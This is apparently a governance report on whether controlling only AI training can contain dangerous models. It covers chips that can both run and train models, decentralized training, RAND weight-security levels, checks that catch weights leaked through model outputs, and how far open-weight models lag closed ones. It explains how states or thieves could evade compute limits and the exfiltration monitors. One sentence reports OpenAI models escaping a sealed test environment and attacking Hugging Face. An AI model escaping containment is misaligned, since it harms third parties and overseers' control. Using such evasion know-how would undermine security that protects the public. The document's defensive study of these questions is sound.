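One of Epoch's data points is EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the Korean company LG. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was among the best models in the world. EXAONE's 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, so the model fits on the card with room for a long conversation.

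Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In its data, Hunyuan 4B, a tiny model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above OpenAI's o1-mini, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning on which o1-mini scored 74%. Small models also have less room to store facts, which matters for work that draws on obscure technical knowledge.

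Epoch's finding concerns new, small models that reach an old level of performance. It does not mean that people can run frontier models at home or that a stolen frontier model is any easier to run. Better security can keep a frontier model's weights away from the owner of a $50,000 server, but it does nothing about small models that their developers publish deliberately. A training-only regime covers those models only if its compute threshold is low enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the EU's threshold and four times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement.

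### What small groups, firms and states can run

A small group with a few thousand dollars can run a model of last year's standard quickly and privately. With several tens of thousands of dollars, it can run a leaked model of K3's size, but at 4 tokens per second the ten-million-token job from the earlier cost comparison would take 29 days. This speed is enough for a patient person with a few well-chosen questions, but too slow for agents that must try many things. The group would do better to rent accelerators for a few days. The cloud company would then have the group's payment details and some chance of noticing what the group was doing, but under the training-only regime nobody would require the company to look.

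A firm can run a frontier-scale model for real work on one or two eight-accelerator machines, bought or rented. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a company that serves K3 to customers from two machines with eight B300s each. At the speed Openzeka measured, one of these machines would finish the ten-million-token job in about an hour and a half if the job could be split into 64 parallel parts. The machine draws about as much power as a few electric ovens, so it would not stand out in satellite images or to an electricity company.

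Even the MIRI draft agreement would leave some of these machines unmonitored. Its limit for unmonitored hardware is sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Eight B300s exceed that, but eight H200s fall below it and still have enough memory for K3 at 2.5 bits per weight.

A state can run as many copies of the model as it can buy chips for. About 500 machines with eight B300s each would fit in a 10-megawatt data center, allowing for cooling and other equipment, and could handle 32,000 short conversations at once. Satellites reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 megawatts. To hide the machines, a state could spread them over fifty ordinary buildings without slowing them down, because each runs its own copy of the model.

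## Whether inference chips can be kept out of training

The accelerators that run Kimi K3 can also train models. A government that controls training hardware but lets inference hardware spread freely therefore needs a way to tell the two apart. Most machines now used for inference would count as training hardware.

### What training demands of a chip

Training and inference use nearly the same arithmetic. At each layer, inference multiplies an input by a matrix of weights. The backward pass in training multiplies the errors by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, then multiplies the errors by the layer's inputs to get a correction for every weight. These are all matrix multiplications, so a programmable chip that can run a model can usually do some training too. How well it trains depends on its precision, its memory, how often it can rewrite the weights and how fast it can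 exchange data with other chips.

Training needs higher precision than inference because it adds tiny corrections to the model's weights. In a common 16-bit format called bfloat16, the possible values around 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are about 0.00012 apart. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model in which each step eventually moved a weight by only about 0.00001. Adding such a small correction to a 16-bit weight of typical size gives a result that rounds back to the old value. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the additions and do the multiplications in lower-precision formats. Inference doesn't change the weights, so 4 bits can be enough.

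The extra copy is part of why training takes so much memory. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 2 for its gradient (the raw correction), 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for two running averages that smooth the corrections. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs 1.15 TB, compared with 36 GB to run it at 4 bits. The chips must also hold every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

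Training rewrites all the weights at every step, whereas an inference chip loads them once. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts about 235,000 updates in a run like DeepSeek-V3's, and the chips have to share their corrections after each one. Data-center links carry over 400 gigabits per second, according to the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange for a model that size would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

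### The main kinds of chip

| Kind of chip | Example | Can it load a stolen model? | Can it train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General GPU | Nvidia's H100 and B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Digital inference accelerator | OpenAI's Jalapeño, unveiled in June 2026 | Yes, if the software supports the model | Usually, but inefficiently |
| Analog in-memory chip | Mythic's M1076 | Only small models | Poorly, because of noise and wear |
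| Photonic chip | Lightmatter's research processor | Only small models so far | Not at a useful scale so far |
| Chip with one model's weights fixed in silicon | Taalas' HC1, shown in February 2026 | No | No, except for small add-ons |

Designers of digital inference accelerators give up some of what training needs in order to produce tokens more cheaply, but how much is often unclear. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reported that the two companies disclosed few details of the chip. OpenAI calls it an inference chip, but that describes its intended use and doesn't prove that it can't be used for training.

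An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the resulting currents add up along a shared wire, so the multiplication happens where the weights are stored. This saves the energy of moving weights, but electrical noise limits the precision. Some designs, including Mythic's, use flash memory, whose cells wear out after roughly 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, which is plenty for loading new models but too few for 235,000 training updates. Mythic's M1076 holds about 80 million weights, so it would take 35,000 of them to hold K3.

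Photonic chips do the multiplication by passing light through adjustable optical parts. They don't wear out in the same way, but noise limits their precision too, and they need conventional electronics for memory and much of the other work.

The clearest separation comes from building a model's weights into the chip. Taalas, a startup, did this in its HC1 chip with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the HC1 produces 16,960 tokens per second at about 200 watts. It can run no other model, according to Heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so it is useless to a thief who has stolen another model's weights. The thief would need a new chip made for the stolen model, and very few factories can make one.

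The drawback is that the chip goes out of date with its model. Taalas also stored most of the weights in 3 bits each, which reduced quality somewhat, and Willison (2026) notes that it plans to use 4 bits in the next generation. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives simulated figures for a multi-chip version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Large companies are still interested. AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip*, describes a Google design that would fix part of the architecture of its Gemini model in the silicon. Google dropped an earlier version that would have fixed the weights as well.

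*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a chip with the model's weights built into its metal wiring. It projects more than 5,000 times the throughput of an H100, but the chip is still only a design. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that extracting the weights from such a chip would cost an attacker 25 times as much as extracting them from software. That makes the chips safer to distribute, though a determined attacker could still recover the model.

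### Reinforcement learning runs mostly on inference

Much of what developers call training is now inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem through ordinary text generation, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way, with more than 800 machines producing attempts over the internet. Epoch AI reports that these machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights. One reason is that Prime Intellect discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because it gave no information about what to change. The machines producing attempts could work from weights several updates old, so they didn't need fast links.

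This is a single run, and its filtering raised the share. The largest developers rarely publish such figures, but reinforcement learning is a substantial part of their work. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If four fifths of the reinforcement learning compute also went on attempts, inference accounted for about 40% of the whole run.

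Lawmakers can count this work as training, and Ord says the EU's threshold does, but detecting it is harder. The MIRI draft agreement allows up to 10^23 FLOP for post-training. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a run that used all of it would need only 2 × 10^22 FLOP on the machines that update the weights, which sixteen H100s could supply in about a month at half their peak 16-bit speed. The other 8 × 10^22 could come from inference hardware that the training-only regime doesn't monitor.

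### Using inference to make a better model

Inference can also produce the material for training a stronger model. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It used a method called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. The program starts with a neural network that looks at a Go position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. Its weights are random, so it plays badly.
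2. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search procedure explores possible continuations and consults the network thousands of times. This is the amplification, because the network plays much better with the search than without it.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its immediate suggestions match the moves the search preferred, and its estimates match the actual results of the games. This is the distillation.
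4. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games, which are therefore of a higher standard.

After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still reached 3,055, which is professional standard. Part of the skill that had required thousands of evaluations per move was now in the weights.

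Nearly all the compute went into playing games. Choosing each move took thousands of evaluations and produced one position to train on. Each use of that position in training took about as much compute as three evaluations. If the trainers used each position about once, playing took hundreds of times as much compute as training. Inspectors who checked only the training machines would have seen well under 1% of the compute.

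Ord is unsure whether the method will work for language models. The gains might run out after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. The method might also work only in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, much as the rules of Go determine the winner. In October 2025 he noted that nobody had yet seen a lab use the method successfully on a language model, although reports suggested that OpenAI had used its o1 model to generate training data for o3.

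Ruiloba Portilla looked in public data for signs of this loop, in which models produce training data in bulk, and found conditions that favor it but no direct evidence of it. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, though his estimates vary widely and one method gives 27-fold. Small models and cheap tokens would help a developer produce training data, but the need to serve customers is enough to explain both trends, so they are weak evidence that anyone is running the loop.

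Reinforcement learning and iterated distillation both still require updating the weights on hardware that can train. Controlling that hardware remains useful, but it covers less of the work than one would infer from the total FLOP.

### Training across weakly connected sites

The need for fast links was the best practical reason to expect training to stay in a few large clusters. Researchers have since found ways to train over much slower links. The best known is DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange and apply the result to every copy. Epoch AI reports that the sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

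The sites can also send less each time. In the Covenant-72B run, they exchanged changes every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to mark its position, making each message 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit changes. Each participant sent about 2 GB per exchange, which would take about four and a half minutes over a 60 megabit-per-second home connection. Anyone with an eight-B200 machine could join without the organizers' approval, and a scoring system checked whether each contribution improved the model.

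| Run | Training setup | Parameters × tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 machines with eight H100s each | 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience 40B, first run | Internet | 40 billion × 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Marin 535B | Centralized, on donated compute | 23 billion active × 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
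| Grok 4 | Centralized | Not published | A few times 10^26 |

According to its developers, Covenant-72B was the largest training run conducted over the internet when it appeared in March 2026, but it used only about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. Its scores were similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. Central clusters are ahead even among open projects. The Marin run described in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) uses about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that decentralized projects seldom report their total costs and that most of the promising results are for models of a few billion parameters.

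According to Epoch AI, the compute used in training runs over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year in late 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips this decade. It expects technique to be less of an obstacle. For comparison, it uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research. A network with Folding@home's peak speed could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold and twenty times the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. A low threshold is therefore much harder to enforce against volunteers than one at the frontier, which may stay out of their reach.

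States and large companies have more chips to spread around. A dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart could share a 10-gigawatt training run, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Companies are already moving toward multi-site training because a single site can't always get enough power and cooling (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). Sites on that scale remain easy to see, but the methods that link them also work for smaller ones, and developers have a commercial reason to improve them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets groups of chips keep training when others fail. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a conventional run did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a run split into 16 groups.

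Hyperdimensional's 2024 commentary *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that a rule based on each customer's use of a data center reveals how to avoid it, which is to split the run until every piece falls below the limit. It was then uncertain whether a run could span sites with different owners or different kinds of hardware. Covenant-72B has since been trained across independently owned sites. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three US nuclear-weapons laboratories jointly continued the training of models with up to 70 billion parameters, using software that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips. The laboratories have since used the system on classified machines.

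Splitting a training run across sites wastes compute. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Suppose the loss continues at that rate as sites are added, and each B300 sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, less than half its peak. Matching a centralized run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would then take about 500 machines with eight B300s each. A state that wanted to run K3 for 32,000 users could hide that many machines in fifty ordinary buildings. If the training-only regime counted them as inference hardware, the state could buy them openly for that purpose and then use them to train.

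### Writing the distinction into law

Governments could define inference chips by their numerical precision, for example by exempting hardware that can only do 4-bit arithmetic. Software can get around this by splitting each 8-bit multiplication into four 4-bit ones and some additions. If the chip can add up the results accurately, it can train at perhaps a quarter of its normal speed. Training has also moved to lower precision, and Epoch AI now assumes 8-bit arithmetic when it estimates what a frontier data center can do. A strict limit would also hinder legitimate users, since the model K3 keeps 55 billion of its parameters at 16 bits.

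A limit on links between chips would slow large runs more. Executive Order 14110 included one in its reporting rule for clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the rule as applying above 10^20 operations per second combined with networking of 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed takes about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 90,000 running at half its peak speed could complete 10^26 FLOP in 26 days without having to report, and any number of machines connected by ordinary internet links would not count together.

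Lawmakers could set the limit much lower, but K3 needs at least eight chips that exchange results at every layer. Any rule that lets people run a frontier-scale model must therefore allow fast links among eight powerful chips, and the Covenant-72B training run combined machines of that size. The rule would still help by making large training runs slower and more expensive. It would not restrict reinforcement learning attempts or synthetic data, which machines can generate without fast links to one another.

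The third option is to exempt only chips that can't rewrite their weights, or can do so only a limited number of times. A limit of 1,000 rewrites rules out ordinary pre-training on the chip, but a thief could still load a stolen model, because that takes only one rewrite. Fixed weights prevent both, but chips that have them can still help with training. The HC1, for example, accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained elsewhere. A developer could confine its reinforcement learning to an adapter and use thousands of these chips to generate the attempts that the adapter is trained on, or use the chips to write training data for a different model.

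Chips with fixed weights are the only ones in the table that a government could let spread freely without also spreading the means to train models or run stolen ones. In 2026 they run only one small model, from 2024. Exempting only these chips would place controls on nearly all the hardware that hospitals and programmers now use for inference. If the exemption also covered machines that can run K3, people could buy the parts of a training cluster without telling anyone, and the authorities would have to check how owners used them.

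## Theft of weights and what it takes to prevent it

Under the training-only regime, a closed model stays contained only if its developer can keep the weights secure. The size of the file helps. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on 21 security experts, points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that so much data is hard to move unnoticed.

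They lose much of this advantage once people use the model, because every machine that serves it needs the weights in memory. Suppose a model of Kimi K3's size has a million users at once, and each eight-accelerator machine handles 64 of them, as in Openzeka's test. The developer then needs about 15,600 machines, each with a complete copy, and many of them may belong to cloud companies. There are more copies in storage and on the clusters where researchers test and modify the model. According to *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A thief needs only one copy, so the model's security depends on the least secure machine that holds the weights.

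### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, provides the usual scale for this kind of security. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 routes to a model's weights, from software flaws to bribery. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

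| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
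| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Encrypted memory, hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

RAND is more cautious about the higher security levels. It says an SL4 system can "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, which RAND considered "currently not possible" in 2024. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The lower levels therefore describe established practice, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses.

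### Anthropic's commitments

According to the FAR.AI talk, AI companies had not said publicly which level they met, so the speaker could only estimate it. A company's safety policy gives some indication of what it is aiming for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

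Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or automate the work of top research teams, but it doesn't commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally. It plans to extend the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of weapons misuse and, once models can automate research, to fund "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

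Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but covers less. RAND designed SL3 largely to reduce the danger from insiders. According to Anthropic's published version history (2026), the company excluded both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from ASL-3 in May 2025. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control.

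In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains the change. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind. That worry is reasonable for one company, but it means that a government relying on containment can't count on voluntary policies for protection against states.

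### Fewer people with access, and encrypted memory

The simplest defense is to let fewer people and programs read the weights. Researchers can usually do their work through an interface that runs or modifies the model without letting them copy it. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace permanent access with temporary permissions that an employee must justify and a colleague must approve. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND expects good interfaces to ease this conflict by letting many people use the model without being able to copy the weights.

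Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software. A cloud company's administrator, or an intruder with the same access, should then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. It doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that leaks them.

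### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on how much data may leave a site works whatever route a thief uses to get in, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. If only 10 GB has left the building, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB over the network. The protection is easy to calculate:

- time to copy the weights = file size in bits / outgoing bits per second

K3's file is 1.56 TB, or 1.25 × 10^13 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 3.5 hours, within a single night. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take about 14 days, giving a security team a fair chance of noticing and cutting the connection.

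A model's answers need little network capacity. At about four bytes of text per token, the machine in Openzeka's test sends out 56 kilobits per second while serving 64 people. If its connection were capped at that rate, copying out K3's weights would take seven years. The million-user service, however, sends out about 880 megabits per second in total, enough to transfer the whole weights file every four hours. Limiting each machine's connection therefore works well against a thief who controls one machine, but much less well against one who controls thousands and takes a small piece of the file from each.

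Developers can tighten the limit on outgoing data by compressing the answers, because text compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests stricter limits for stronger models. The strongest would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. Images and video need much more capacity, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes physically separating the machines that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output. The same paper shows that thieves can compress weights too, so a limit delays theft less than the weights' original file size suggests.

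RAND recorded a heated debate among experts about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they don't work and would badly hurt legitimate use. The figures for text support the first group if the developer enforces the limit in hardware and on every route out. Anthropic has moved in this direction and now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

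### Checking that outgoing text is really the model's

A compromised server could still hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, since a reply can be worded in many plausible ways. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check for this.

It relies on the way models choose words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one with the help of random numbers. A starting value called the seed determines those numbers, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer again. The check has three steps:

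1. The server that passes answers to customers records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated machine reruns a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate if the answers differ by more than the hardware can explain.

Small differences are normal, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the rounding varies. This sometimes changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way. The rerun takes fairly little compute, since the machine can check a whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

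Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that any attacker could hide in a server's answers. Where the check accepts only one token, the server's choice carries no information, and where it accepts two, the choice carries at most one bit. Adding this up over a whole answer gives a ceiling on the leak. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, the ceiling was under 0.5% of the data an unchecked server could send. A theft would therefore take at least 200 times longer, so a 1 TB model that could have leaked in about a day would take more than 200 days. For the million-user service, the time would rise from four hours to about a month.

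These figures assume that the logs and the checking machine are secure, that the attacker can't predict which answers the machine will check, and that the weights can't be taken out by any other route. The experiments used standard decoding, but K3's fastest speeds depend on speculative decoding, which the check would have to accommodate.

Deciding when the system should raise an alarm is difficult, and Rinberg and colleagues left the question open. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token that the check classes as dangerous. Across 250 answers, this rule gave false alarms on nearly all honest traffic and never caught the weaker of two simulated attackers.

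Their own method adds up evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain discrepancies of various sizes. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious answers are more common than in those measurements, and falls after clean ones. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, no matter how long the system runs, as long as the prompts, model and software resemble those used for calibration.

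The method caught the weaker attacker, who doesn't know the seeds, in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. Against an attacker who knows the seeds, it caught the faster leaks from two of the models, but within 250 answers it missed nearly all leaks from the other two, which are mixture-of-experts models like K3. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

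The leaks this defense missed were very slow. One carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief who controlled all 15,600 machines in the million-user service would need almost six months to copy K3's weights. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so the defense protects large files much better than small secrets.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that if weights leak slowly enough, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. That is plausible for a commercial thief, given Epoch AI's finding that small models caught up with the frontier on benchmarks within 6 to 12 months. The delay does less for safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so a year later. For a government, the main benefit of the delay is that it gives security staff time to find the intruder.

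### Known thefts and other leaks

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, up to early 2024 in which the weights of one of the world's most capable models permanently leaked. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaks followed authorized sharing, so stronger defenses against hackers would not have prevented them. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

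Other incidents are easy to confuse with theft of weights. A hacker group took source code from Microsoft in 2022, which RAND cites as an example of a breach at a company that invests heavily in security. In March 2026, nearly 3,000 unpublished files for Anthropic's blog leaked, including a description of a coming model but not the model itself, according to eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So developers now need defenses that can withstand AI agents as well as human hackers. A model's abilities can also be copied through its outputs, without access to the weights. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models in September 2026, according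 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The public record probably understates how much thieves have taken. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. State intruders usually stay hidden for years. A government therefore can't treat the lack of a confirmed theft as evidence that a model is contained.

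### The cost of security against states

Security that can withstand a determined state, known as SL5, would take years to build and would slow research. RAND acknowledges this, though it wants developers to invest in such security. SL5 requires new kinds of data centers and puts security well ahead of convenience. For example, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. An analysis of data-center standards by the US think tank FAI adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data in AI clusters, and that shutting down machines to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

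More modest improvements also take a lot of staff time and delay other work. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, which suggests that a company can manage an effort of this size. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the effort achieved SL4, let alone SL5.

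Supporters of stronger security reply that long construction times are a reason to start early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins with the measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. According to MATS, a research training program, Thiergart and Tzfati's group is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers and aims to show by 2028 how to build real ones.

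Making everyone share the cost of security would address the fear of falling behind. The think tank IFP has proposed a US national effort to reach SL5, and IAPS recommends a standard for AI data centers that governments could write into their purchasing and export rules. Work on such standards has begun. A July 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included sessions on an SL3 standard from RAND and on SL5.

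These replies deal with the cost better than with the timing. If the first SL5 data centers open in 2028 or later, developers will have served several generations of models from less secure machines by then. A government that licenses dangerous models in the meantime accepts that a capable state may be able to steal them.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. Controls on training clusters help because a thief with only the technique still has to train a model. But a stolen technique could help someone train a dangerous model below the legal compute threshold.

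## Published weights and copying through a model's outputs

A model's capabilities can spread even if nobody steals its weights. The developer may publish them, or a competitor may train its own model on the answers the first model gives to customers. The training-only regime has no rule against either.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Publishing weights weakens the regime more when open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Researchers usually measure this distance as a lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

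In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. By that generous test, the average lag was four months. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the average to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

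Governments have paid particular attention to hacking skills. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

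In October, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on a cybersecurity version of its index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has "broadly held" since the summer. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

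The lag also grows every day until a better open model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on another general index when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. His release-day figures therefore tend to be lower than Epoch AI's daily averages. He gets 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

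It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI development. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents. But these figures measure the time taken to match the first model of an era, and closed developers release better ones in the meantime. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

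### Why the real lag may be longer or shorter

All these figures measure time from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They suppose that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before the public got Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. On that timeline, if Fable 5 came from the same training run as Mythos, Ergo reached that score more than nine months after Anthropic finished training the model. Epoch AI adds that leading developers don't always release their most capable models.

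Epoch AI suspects that small open models are tuned to benchmarks. Such tuning probably inflates the scores of larger open models too, since Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on the set of benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. When Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its office, the open models struggled even with the clearly defined ones.

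Other biases make the lag look too long. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score is more likely than others to have been lucky. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, the lucky early result will more often come from a closed model. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it didn't tune its setup to get their best performance.

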